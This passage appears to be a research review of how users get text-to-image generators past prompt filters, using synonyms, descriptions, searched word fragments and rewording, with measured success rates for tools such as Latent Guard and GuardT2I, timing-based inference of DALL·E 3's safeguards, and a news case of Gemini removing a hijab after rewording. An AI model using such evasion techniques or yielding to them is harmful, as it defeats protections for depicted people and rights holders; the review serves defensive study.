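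Some of the difference may come from the generators' training data rather than from how they process text. A model trained on few forbidden pictures will draw them badly however clear the prompt is. The difference also depends on which judge counts the violations. For the prompts of Li and colleagues that passed the classifier, the judge used for the table found fewer violations from SDXL than from Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the other judge found more.

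When Li and colleagues allowed four pictures per prompt, their method succeeded 29.2% of the time by one judge and 33.3% by the other, averaged over the six systems. Without the rules that pick out wordings likely to exploit the mismatch, it succeeded 25.7% and 28.8% of the time, so the rules added less than five percentage points. This small difference is only weak evidence against the theory, because the rest of the method also looks for wordings that evade filters and keep the original meaning. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much of the success the mismatch explains.

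On OpenAI's GPT-image-2, 93.3% of the prompts got through and 22.2% led to a violating picture on the first try, according to both judges. The sample was small, as the published percentages fit 45 prompts, which would make 22.2% ten pictures.

### Turning a horse into a swan

The filter tests can't easily show why a generator draws one thing and not another, partly because the subject matter limits what researchers can publish. The entity-swapping experiment by Shahgir and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses harmless objects.

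They wrote 100 pairs of sentences by hand, each pair differing by a single noun, as in "a swan swimming in a lake" and "a horse swimming in a lake". The objects had to look different, and the generator was supposed to be able to draw both. A program made another 1,000 pairs from existing photo captions by replacing a noun in each. This set was messier and included pairs such as a herd of zebras and images of zebras, which no one could tell apart in a picture.

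Shahgir and colleagues used an automatic search to look for five word fragments that, when added to the first sentence of a pair, would make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw the second. They ran the search ten times for each pair and generated five pictures each time. An attempt succeeded if at least three of the five pictures matched the second sentence and not the first. They had to judge 5,000 pictures for the hand-written pairs alone.

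A model that answers questions about pictures did most of the judging. To check it, Shahgir and colleagues had three volunteers label a sample of 200 and took the majority answer as correct. The volunteers agreed fairly well. The researchers chose InstructBLIP, the best of the four models they considered, which matched the majority 86% of the time on whether a swap had worked. If its errors were independent from picture to picture, taking a majority of five similar pictures would reduce them to about 2%. But a model that confuses two objects is likely to do so in all five pictures, so the real error rate is probably higher.

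The search succeeded in 26.4% of attempts on the hand-written pairs and 18.9% on the automatic ones. Success often depended heavily on the direction of the swap. Turning the horse into a swan worked in nine of ten attempts, but turning the swan into a horse failed in all ten. A fish in an aquarium became a turtle in 90% of attempts, but a turtle never became a fish. Other pairs were more balanced. A man reading in a library became a woman in 70% of attempts, and the reverse worked in 50%. Swaps between a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions.

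Shahgir and colleagues found almost no relation between success and how much more natural one sentence was than the other. They had a language model score how predictable each sentence was, and the difference between the scores had a correlation of 0.05 with success. Naturalness had seemed the obvious explanation, since swans swim in lakes more often than horses do, but two other measures correlated better with success.

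The first is the base success rate, which is how often the generator draws the target when someone simply asks for it:

Base success rate = successful pictures ÷ pictures attempted

The estimate is based on 64 pictures per sentence. If Stable Diffusion struggles to draw a dragon guarding treasure from a plain request, adding a few fragments is unlikely to help.

The second measure captures what the generator expects to find in a scene. Shahgir and colleagues removed the noun, leaving "a ___ swimming in a lake", and called the result the baseline. They then compared its embedding with those of the two full sentences:

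Δ₂ = cos(original, baseline) − cos(target, baseline)

The paper is inconsistent about which symbol stands for the original and which for the target. This section uses the order that fits the paper's explanation and results.

Suppose the baseline has a similarity of 0.95 with the swan sentence and 0.85 with the horse sentence. Going from swan to horse, Δ₂ is 0.95 − 0.85 = +0.10, so the search has to push the generator away from what it would draw by default. Going from horse to swan, Δ₂ is −0.10, and the default helps the search. On the hand-written pairs, the average success rate was 40% when Δ₂ was negative and 12% when it was positive. The correlation was a moderate −0.39, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

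The measures work better together. Shahgir and colleagues called a base success rate high if it was at least 90%.

| Base success rate of target | Δ₂ | Success, hand-written pairs | Success, automatic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negative | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| High | Positive | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Low | Negative | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| Low | Positive | 4.7% | 8.7% |

A swap had a 60% chance of success (based on 27 pairs) when the generator could draw the target reliably and was already biased towards it, and about a 5% chance (based on 19 pairs) when neither was true. The gap was much narrower on the automatic pairs, which Shahgir and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of those pairs, but the best and worst combinations were the same.

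The result suggests why a vague description can be enough. "A small whiskered pet" could be a rabbit or a hamster, but if the generator is already likely to draw a cat on a windowsill, the description only has to avoid ruling one out. Shahgir and colleagues did not test descriptions, so this is a guess. They came across substitution by accident. Their search often included the target's own name in the fragments it added, and when they barred it from using "castle", it used "palace", "chateau" and "fort" instead and worked just as well.

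That habit is also a reason not to apply the success rates to filters. A blocklist would catch many of the added fragments because they name the target, and the rest often look like gibberish. The experiment included no filter, so a 60% chance of changing the picture doesn't show how often a prompt would get past one.

Newer generators may also behave differently. Fragments found with Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not work on the older version 1.4, or on DALL·E 3. When the researchers ran a fresh search on version 1.4, the lopsided pattern reappeared, with success rates of 55% for the best combination and 6% for the worst. Both Stable Diffusion versions use a single CLIP-type encoder, as early diffusion models generally did. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) notes that SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine several encoders, so a phrase that misleads one of them may not mislead the others.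 Shahgir and colleagues left open whether generators outside the Stable Diffusion family share the bias.

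## From late 2023: language models that rewrite or judge the prompt

In October 2023, OpenAI released DALL·E 3, which put a large language model in front of the image generator. Users wrote to ChatGPT, and GPT-4, the model it ran on at the time, wrote the prompt that the generator received. This gave the system a first check that interpreted English far better than a word list or a small classifier could.

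### Refusing a request or softening it

GPT-4 can refuse to write a prompt or write a milder one than the user wanted. Suppose the provider that forbids cats tells its language model not to request pictures of them, and a user asks for "a small whiskered pet that purrs, asleep on a windowsill". The model may recognise the cat and refuse, or it may write a prompt for a rabbit dozing in the sun, so the user gets a picture of the wrong animal.

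A language model can apply a rule without the list of every wording that a blocklist needs, because it can work out what several harmless words mean together. It can also draw on general knowledge, so "the grinning animal that Alice meets in a tree" may be no harder for it to recognize as a cat than the name of a breed. These abilities may explain why, in the 2026 test by Li and colleagues, lookalike descriptions got past the language model less often than they got past the small classifier.

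Rewriting can also help a later text check by restoring the word that the user avoided, but it sometimes spoils harmless requests. OpenAI warned that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, and early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Language models also don't always follow their instructions. OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines, which included showing a wider variety of people. Better instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewrite by another model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second rewrite, partly for speed and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other and don't measure safety, but a provider faces the same choice between speed and how closely the model follows instructions when those instructions concern forbidden content.

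### Inferring how DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 work

OpenAI named the kinds of safeguard in DALL·E 3 but did not explain how they work together. Villa and colleagues tested whether DALL·E 3 had simply inherited its predecessor's filters by sending both systems the same 84 prompts for harmful pictures, written in less common languages.

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
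| DALL·E 3 refused | 11 | 18 |

DALL·E 3 accepted eight of the 26 prompts that DALL·E 2 refused, so it did not apply DALL·E 2's filters to the user's text. It was barely stricter overall, refusing 29 prompts compared with DALL·E 2's 26.

Another possible explanation for the eight exceptions was that DALL·E 3 might have applied the old filters after rewriting, when the language model had already removed the offending words. Villa and colleagues therefore took the 100 rewritten prompts with the highest harm scores among those DALL·E 3 had accepted, and gave them to DALL·E 2. It refused 23, so they concluded that DALL·E 3 did not apply the old filters either before or after rewriting. However, some of the 23 refusals could have come from DALL·E 2's check on the finished picture, which depends on what DALL·E 2 drew. The result therefore shows that the two systems had different safeguards, but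 not necessarily different text filters.

The same problem affects a test of OpenAI's public moderation service, which scores text for eleven kinds of harm. Villa and colleagues ran 3,402 prompts through the service and DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 accepted 19 of the 363 prompts that the service flagged, which they took as evidence that the service played no part in DALL·E 3's refusals. But DALL·E 3 refused 95% of the flagged prompts and only 43% of the others. A related classifier with a higher threshold would produce much the same pattern, and OpenAI lists the moderation service among the classifiers it applied to ChatGPT conversations.

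Villa and colleagues also timed the refusals to infer how each system filtered requests. They inferred that DALL·E 2 checked the prompt against a word list and then ran a slower check, possibly using embeddings, and that DALL·E 3 rewrote the prompt, checked the rewritten text, and then checked the image.

To measure softening, they used the moderation service's eleven scores as a list of numbers and compared its length before and after rewriting:

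Change in toxicity = (length after − length before) ÷ length before × 100%

If a prompt scores 0.8 for violence, 0.6 for harassment and zero for everything else, the length is 1. If the rewritten prompt scores 0.08 and 0.06, the length falls to 0.1, a change of −90%. This figure and the cosine similarity together distinguish a prompt that has become milder from one that has changed the subject.

DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the English prompts. Rewriting reduced their toxicity by 64% on average, with a median reduction of 84%. The average is lower because rewriting reduced toxicity much less for some prompts than for the typical one, or increased it. Refused prompts have no rewritten version to score, so these figures exclude the requests that the language model treated most strictly.

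These are also scores for text, and the picture may change much less. In one published example, a user asked for a photograph of a starving, injured child. The rewritten prompt described the child as malnourished, kept the injuries and asked for a picture that would inspire empathy. Its toxicity score was 98% lower, although it described nearly the same scene. The language model had replaced harsh words with mild ones that could produce a similar picture, as someone evading a filter would.

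DALL·E 3 still had gaps where the language model and the image model interpreted a prompt differently, and in languages with little training data.

Villa and colleagues proposed six countermeasures. Four would limit what attackers can learn. A provider could make refusals take as long as successful requests, hide the rewritten prompt, send less internal data to the user's browser, and remember refused prompts for a while so that repeating them reveals nothing new. The other two, translating prompts from less common languages before checking them and using the same filters on all the provider's models, would directly change which prompts get through. The researchers checked that artificial delays could imitate real response times, but they did not test whether any of the measures stopped attacks. Remembering refused prompts would do little against substitution, because changing one word makes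 a new prompt. Hiding the rewritten prompt would make it harder to learn which wordings survive, but honest users would also lose the explanation for an unexpected picture.

### Filters that compare meanings

Running a language model on every prompt is slow and takes a lot of computation. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, proposed a filter that needs less computation and still uses a list, but compares meanings instead of spellings. With 578 forbidden concepts, it added about a millisecond per prompt, whereas the language model they tested took 383 milliseconds.

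Comparing the embedding of a whole prompt with the embedding of "cat" works badly, because the prompt also contains other things. "A cat asleep on a windowsill" is partly about sleep and windowsills. Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of the generator's own text encoder. For each concept on the list, the layer gives more weight to the words in the prompt that bear on it, so "whiskered" and "pet" should count for more than "windowsill" when the concept is "cat". The filter then applies a simple rule:

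Refuse the prompt if cos(h_c, h_p) > t for any concept c on the list

Here h_c is the embedding of the concept, h_p is the embedding of the prompt weighted for that concept, and t is a threshold the provider chooses.

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts that contained a forbidden concept, along with near copies that left it out. In the cat example, a pair might be "a cat asleep on a windowsill" and "a vase standing on a windowsill". Training moves the first towards "cat" and the second away from it. When trained with the near copies, the filter rated a harmful prompt containing a synonym as more suspicious than a harmless prompt 91% of the time, compared with 61% without them and 50% for guessing.

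The main test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so guessing would also score about 50%. The table shows how often each method labelled a prompt correctly.

| Method | Harmful prompts name the concept | Harmful prompts use a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| Direct comparison of CLIP embeddings | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% |

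Both columns use the same harmless prompts, so any fall in accuracy comes from the harmful half, and the share of harmful prompts caught falls by twice as much as accuracy. With synonyms, that share fell by 51 percentage points for the word list and only 8 for Latent Guard. The language model did no worse on synonyms, as one would expect if it classifies prompts by meaning, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time in both columns.

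Latent Guard did almost as well on 145 concepts that were not in its training data, so a provider can add a concept without retraining the filter. It still needs the right concepts on its list. On a separate set of prompts, cutting the list to a tenth of its size reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 54.8%. The synonym test is easy, because a language model made the prompts by replacing the concept with another word for it. The test doesn't show how well the filter would handle "a small whiskered pet", or ketchup in place of blood.

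*GuardT2I*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024, not the SneakyPrompt team), translates the generator's embedding of the prompt back into words. Millière had suggested doing something similar with the finished picture. If a user types a meaningless string that the encoder places near "cat", the translation might be "a cat on a sofa". The filter checks the translation against a short word list and compares it with the original prompt. The translation of a harmless prompt should closely match the original, so a large difference is a warning sign.

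This method suits meaningless strings better than substituted words. "A small whiskered pet asleep on a windowsill" might come back as a sentence about a cat, which the word list would catch, or it might come back unchanged and pass both checks. The results fit that concern. When Yang and colleagues tuned the filter to catch 95% of the attack prompts, it wrongly refused 6.6% of harmless prompts if the attacks were strings from MMA-Diffusion, but 35.0% if they were prompts that people had written without explicit words, because those were much harder to distinguish from harmless prompts.

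Later tests support this. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts for risky pictures and gave them to Stable Diffusion 1.4. With no filter, 79.0% of the prompts produced a risky picture in at least one of two tries. A word list cut that to 11.9%, and a classifier based on the text's meaning cut it to 17.0%. Combining both with two image checkers cut it to 8.9%. The word list did well partly because Zhang and colleagues had built it for these prompts after finding that existing lists missed too much.

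They then reworded the prompts with five attack methods, and the two text filters missed different attacks. The strings from MMA-Diffusion often got past the word list, but they got past the classifier less often than prompts from any other method, because their meaning was still close to the forbidden one. Prompts that a language model had rewritten using metaphor and association got past the classifier more often. Huang and colleagues likewise found that text-focused defences stop explicit words but miss visual synonyms.

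*SafeGuider* (2025) retested GuardT2I alongside another freely available text filter and found attack success rates of 25.00% to 37.88%. GuardT2I's developers had reported an average of 11.7%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the average depends on the mix of attacks. In the developers' own test, human-written sexual prompts succeeded 26.4% of the time.

Researchers are still trying to integrate the filter more closely with the generator. *InGuard* (2026) classifies prompts using the generator's own text encoder, weakens forbidden concepts in the embedding, and checks the picture partway through generation. Sharing an encoder removes one source of disagreement between filter and generator, but the filter still has to learn which embeddings lead to forbidden pictures.

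### The Guardian's test of a head covering

In October 2026 the Guardian tested whether AI assistants would remove the hijab from a picture of an AI-generated woman. Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's assistant, complied. Google's Gemini did so when asked to make her look more "western". According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), Gemini had first refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent.

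The second request gave Gemini a goal, "Western", without describing the removal of the hijab or using a synonym for it. Gemini then removed the hijab, which it had just refused to do. A check for requests to remove clothing would have missed the new wording, but one that compared the finished picture with the original could have detected the missing head covering.

A single changed answer could be chance, because language models can respond differently to the same request. SmarterArticles reports that Gemini also removed a Sikh man's turban after a change of wording, which makes chance less likely. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab without any rewording, but both refused to remove a dress. Their rules evidently covered undressing someone but not uncovering their hair, so better detection of substituted words would not have prevented the hijab's removal.

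### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

Some theorists argue that no prompt filter can catch everything, however well its developers train it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) made this argument about language models that produce text. A capable model can follow instructions much as a computer runs a program, and no general method can determine what every possible program will do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues therefore argued that whether an output has a forbidden meaning is, in general, undecidable. They also pointed out that a user can assemble something forbidden from permitted parts. With pictures, someone could ask separately for a furry tail, two pointed ears and whiskers, and paste them together.

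The undecidability argument applies only loosely to image generators. Prompts are limited in length and a diffusion model runs for a fixed number of steps, so the provider can always find out what a prompt produces by generating the picture. The argument about permitted parts, however, applies directly to pictures.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that when filters have less computing power than the model they protect, there can be harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Suppose one user locks the words "draw a cat" inside a puzzle that takes a million steps to open, and another locks "draw a teapot" inside a similar puzzle. A filter limited to a thousand steps cannot tell the two apart, so it has to accept both or refuse both. The model can run a million steps, so it opens the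 first puzzle and draws a cat. Refusing everything that looks like a puzzle doesn't solve the problem, because the harmful prompts covered by the proof look the same to the filter as harmless ones.

The proof assumes that such puzzles have no shortcut, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also shows only that some language models are impossible to filter in this way, namely those that will solve the puzzle and carry out the request inside. A text encoder such as CLIP can't do that. In DALL·E 3, GPT-4 might solve a simple puzzle, but it would then have to write out the request for the image model, and a later filter could check that text. The result matters more for newer systems in which a single model handles both language and images.

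The assumption that the filter is weaker can also be wrong. Some filters are small, such as GuardT2I, which has about half as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator it protected in the tests. But a provider could put a very large language model in front of a modest image generator. Most substitutions also don't need a puzzle. A good filter could work out what "a small whiskered pet" means, so the theory explains why no filter can be perfect, but not why real filters miss ordinary descriptions.

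Defenders of practical filters reply that an imperfect filter is still useful if it makes evasion harder. Yang and colleagues tested this by designing an attack with full knowledge of GuardT2I. Changes that helped a prompt pass the filter also made it less likely to produce a forbidden picture. At the most successful setting, 62% of prompts passed and about 26% of those led to a forbidden picture, for an attack success rate of 16%. At the setting that evaded the filter most often, 71% passed but the success rate was 9%.

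Doubling the length of the search raised the best result to 24%. Each prompt then took about 30 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly two hours of computing for each success. That would deter a casual user. But an attack needs far less computing once someone shares a prompt that works, and a person who can describe the forbidden thing in ordinary words may not need a search at all. The reply is therefore more convincing for automated attacks than for substitution by hand.

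### How many harmless prompts filters refuse

Yang and colleagues set the thresholds of GuardT2I and three commercial moderation services strictly enough that each caught 95% of the attack prompts, then counted the harmless prompts each one refused.

| Filter | Human-written attacks | MMA-Diffusion strings | Average over six sets of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I | 35.0% | 6.6% | 19.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.1% | 40.2% | 27.6% |
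| AWS Comprehend | 95.6% | 5.0% | 49.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 98.3% | 57.6% | 62.7% |

Two of the services would have had to refuse almost every harmless prompt to catch nearly all the human-written attacks. Of the two kinds of attack shown, the human-written ones are closer to substitution because they avoid explicit words.

Users of those services would not have seen refusal rates like these, because the providers don't set their thresholds to catch 95% of attacks. The figures are also from 2024, and the services may have improved since. The more recent refusal rates for ChatGPT Images 2.5 aren't comparable, because OpenAI measured them on prompts designed to break its rules.

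In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues set GuardT2I to refuse 5% of harmless prompts, and 11.7% of attacks with sexual content succeeded. Refusing 5% is a lot for a public service, where harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones. Some of GuardT2I's false alarms came from rare technical terms. A translator trained on few examples of a term is likely to produce text that differs from the original prompt, and the filter treats that difference as a sign of an attack.

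## From late 2023: people and characters requested by description

A filter can block a celebrity's name, but the generator has also learned to associate the person's face, clothes, job and usual surroundings with one another. A user who mentions enough of these traits may still get a picture of that person.

Suppose a provider allows pictures of most cats but not of Biscuit, an invented celebrity cat who lives on a railway platform and often wears a stationmaster's cap. The generator has trained on a million pictures of cats, including 5,000 of Biscuit.

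| What the picture shows | Training pictures | Pictures of Biscuit | Biscuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| A cat on a railway platform | 6,000 | 4,000 | 67% |
| A cat on a railway platform in a stationmaster's cap | 2,100 | 2,000 | 95% |

If the generator draws roughly in proportion to its training images, the prompt "a cat" almost never produces Biscuit, while "a cat in a cap on a platform" nearly always does. Deleting the word "Biscuit" from every prompt doesn't change either probability.

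### What a generator learns along with a name

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four downloadable generators the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, and altered versions of those names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They used face recognition to compare the results with real photographs. The likeness tended to be closer for more famous people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. When a generator had not learned to link a name to a face, it produced a plausible invented face, which usually varied more from one picture to the next.

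Changing a few letters of a name can keep the person from appearing in the image at all. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that fictional characters also generally disappeared after even a minor misspelling. A description is less fragile because it doesn't depend on exact spelling.

Image generators sometimes depict a real person when the prompt doesn't ask for one. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that ordinary product phrases for T-shirts made Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce people who had modelled the clothes for online shops. The researchers could identify one of them by name. The prompts contained no names for a filter to block, although this is an old generator and it was copying particular photographs.

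Keeping protected pictures out of the training data may not solve the problem either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. The generator still drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man when asked for them by name, perhaps because some of the photographs showed costumes and toys. The paper shows selected pictures made with different settings, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

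### OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3

Suggestive key words produced public figures (the synonym effect), and the early version of DALL·E 3 also sometimes drew a real person from a request as vague as "a famous pop-star". OpenAI added safeguards for the launch version and then ran two tests.

For the first, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts requesting public figures. A classifier looked for faces in the pictures, GPT-4 identified them, and people reviewed the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's. That is a good result, although a system that failed on 0.6% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of producing no public figures in 500 prompts.

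The low early figure of 2.5% is surprising because OpenAI also says the early version could "reliably" draw public figures. The most likely explanation is that the language model was already removing most of the names.

The second test used 500 prompts from early users that OpenAI had previously found likely to produce images of public figures. The requests for a person were less explicit than in the synthetic prompts, which makes this the better test of substitution.

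| Outcome with the launch version | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image generation component refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Picture with a public figure | about 0.7% |

The third percentage is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%. About 37% of the prompts produced a picture visible to the user, and about one in 50 of those pictures showed a public figure. The second stage, which included the image classifier, stopped nearly as many requests as ChatGPT did, so ChatGPT alone would have let many more through. OpenAI gave no result for the early version on these prompts. It also didn't report how many of the refused prompts would have produced a public figure, so it is unclear how many refusals were necessary.

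The language model also substituted words when it removed names from prompts. In OpenAI's examples, it changed Kim Jong-un to "a political leader", LeBron James to "a professional basketball player" and Nelson Mandela to "a well-respected elderly black politician". It left much of each scene as the user had written it. OpenAI published these examples to show that the early version sometimes drew public figures whom users hadn't explicitly requested.

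The Mandela description is much narrower than the other two because it leaves out his name but keeps his age, race, career and reputation. The language model could have written "a man" instead, which would have been safer but further from what the user wanted.

### The January 2024 images of Taylor Swift

OpenAI's results applied to DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT, and the company warned that the model's other interfaces had different safeguards. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft also used DALL·E 3 in a free online image tool called Designer.

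In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Microsoft Designer to make pictures of celebrities. Estimates of the images' views range from 27 million, in the OECD's *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024), to more than 45 million, in the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*.

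Microsoft said it was investigating and that its rules prohibited such pictures. According to 404 Media, it also added protections to Designer. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the images "alarming and terrible". But according to Neowin's *Microsoft offers more details on how it is fighting against attacks*, the company found no evidence that Designer had made these images. Both accounts could be partly right, since members of the channel may have used Designer for other celebrities and a different tool for Swift.

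The incident is therefore weak evidence about any one filter, but it shows why OpenAI's test results may not apply to another company's product, even one that uses the same generator.

### How often characters appear without their names

Fictional characters are easier to study than real people, because researchers can publish the pictures without invading anyone's privacy. He and colleagues tested 50 of them, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, mainly on a downloadable generator called Playground v2.5. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, judged whether each character was recognisable, with an accuracy of 82.5%.

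About 60% of the characters appeared when the prompt named them, and about 48% appeared when the prompt instead gave a 60-word description. He and colleagues ranked 100 descriptions of each character by how close their embeddings were to the name's. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters (48%), and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16, or about a third.

Much shorter prompts could also work. Asking for a plumber from a video game was enough to get Mario. Other prompts used keywords that often appeared with the character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. Five of these keywords did almost as well as a full description, and 20 did better. Words that a language model associated with the character were usually less effective, which supports the idea that the generator learns these links from captions. Some descriptions also produced characters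 in DALL·E 3, which refused prompts containing their names.

### Rewriting and negative prompts

Next, He and colleagues tried two defences. They imitated DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting by giving GPT-4 the instructions that OpenAI's system used. They also added a negative prompt, a separate list of things for the generator to avoid.

With a negative prompt, a diffusion model makes two predictions at each step, one for the prompt and one for the list. It then moves away from the second:

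Final prediction = negative + w × (prompt − negative)

Here w is a strength setting greater than 1. Suppose w is 5, and a red cap scores 8 in the prediction for the prompt and 10 in the prediction for the negative prompt. The final score is 10 + 5 × (8 − 10) = 0, so the cap disappears. If a wrench scores 10 for the prompt and 2 for the negative prompt, its final score is 2 + 5 × (10 − 2) = 42, so it stays in the image. Real predictions contain thousands of numbers that don't correspond neatly to caps and wrenches, but this example shows why a negative prompt can remove the cap when writing "no red cap" in the prompt may not.

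The table gives averages over three runs on Playground v2.5. The negative prompts contained the character's name and ten keywords. The last column measures, from 0 to 1, how well the picture kept the character's general traits, such as being a cartoon mouse.

| Defence | Characters recognised, out of 50 | Match with general traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt | 20.7 | 0.72 |
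| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Both | 4.3 | 0.81 |

With prompt rewriting alone, almost half of the recognised characters still appeared. The rewritten prompt for "Mario" removed the name but kept a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Failed rewrites contained an average of 0.67 of the five words most strongly linked to the character in LAION, compared with 0.39 for successful ones. OpenAI's rewritten prompts for public figures had the same weakness.

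The two defences together also worked well on three other image generators, leaving between 1.7 and 4.7 characters out of 50. They were less effective on a video generator, where the number fell from 28.3 to 11.3.

However, all these figures are for prompts that named the character. A negative prompt has to name or describe what the generator should avoid, so the system must first work out which character the user wants. This is much harder when the user describes Mario than when the user types his name. In their tests, He and colleagues assumed that a provider could do this. When they put the correct name in the negative prompt for requests that only described a character, the number of characters recognised fell by more than half. They also sketched two ways to identify the character automatically, but did not build a complete system.

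A later approach leaves that work to the generator. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction to be creative and avoid infringing copyright, and reports that a request for Mario then produced a non-infringing picture. The instruction can help only if the model recognises that a request would produce a protected character.

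### Fourteen generators in March 2026

The problem persisted in 2026. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 generators on 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. When a prompt described the subject's appearance without naming it, the generators on average refused 7–8% of the time and produced a recognisable image of the subject 27–28% of the time. Three of the 14 were downloadable models that never refused, so the average refusal rate for the 11 commercial systems was about 9–10%.

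Most of the commercial systems were much more likely to refuse a prompt that named the subject than one that described it. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of prompts that named the subject, and nearly all of those where the subject wasn't a logo.

Hoag and colleagues published a smaller set of results for three subjects. Each of the 14 generators received four prompts per subject, two with the name and two without.

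| Subject | Refused | Recognisable in the picture | Not recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

When the generators didn't refuse, they drew a recognisable Wonder Woman in 40 of 41 cases but a recognisable Daniel Craig in only 19 of 49. Celebrities were also the least often recognised category in the full test. A costume is easy to describe, but a description of an actor's hair, eyes and jaw could fit thousands of people. The test may understate the risk for real people because its descriptions focused on appearance, and a job or a famous event can identify someone better than a description of their face.

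The absolute rates are uncertain. The model that classified the pictures was right only 67.7% of the time on a labelled set, where always answering "no" would have scored 53.5%. It also tended to report protected subjects that weren't there, and it counted any protected subject, even one the prompt hadn't described. Comparisons between categories are probably more reliable, unless the model was worse at recognising some subjects than others.

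### The lawsuit against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Their 110-page complaint includes dozens of pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions, according to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025). Some of the pictures came from prompts that didn't name a character. An analysis from Georgetown Law cites the prompt "animated toys", which produced scenes from *Toy Story*, and describes such examples as perhaps the most damning part of the complaint.

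The studios argue that Midjourney could have prevented the copying by controlling its training data or its users' prompts, or through other technical measures. Filtering generic prompts would do little good, since refusing "animated toys" would mostly stop people who wanted ordinary toys. Controlling the training data or checking the finished picture would probably work better for these prompts. The studios chose their examples to support their case, so the examples don't show how often generic prompts produce protected characters.

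The case was still in progress in autumn 2026. Midjourney had asked the court to narrow it, citing a Supreme Court ruling that limits internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. The studios opposed the request, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. On 29 September a judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). That material could show how many pictures of each character the models were trained on.

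### Providers' rules on public figures

OpenAI tried to prevent its DALL·E models from making any picture of a public figure. It dropped that policy in March 2025, when it released image generation in GPT-4o. The new rules, which Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, allowed pictures of adult public figures but let those people opt out. OpenAI would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, along with erotic, hateful and certain other kinds of content.

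OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited users from editing pictures of real people without the explicit consent of those pictured. In October 2025 the company tightened the rules for its video app, Sora, after complaints from the family of Martin Luther King Jr. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but allowed their representatives to object, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

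OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit impersonation, non-consensual intimate content, and using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also prohibit circumventing the company's safeguards, so evading a filter can break the rules regardless of what the user makes. According to Hoag and colleagues, Google's guidelines describe safeguards for celebrities that apply to both the prompt and the image.

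Since OpenAI changed its policy, someone who wants an ordinary picture of a politician can type the name. Substitution still matters for minors, people who have opted out, and forbidden scenes, where a user could name the person openly and disguise what is happening instead. An opt-out list of names would not stop descriptions, so the provider would also need a way to recognise the person in the finished picture.

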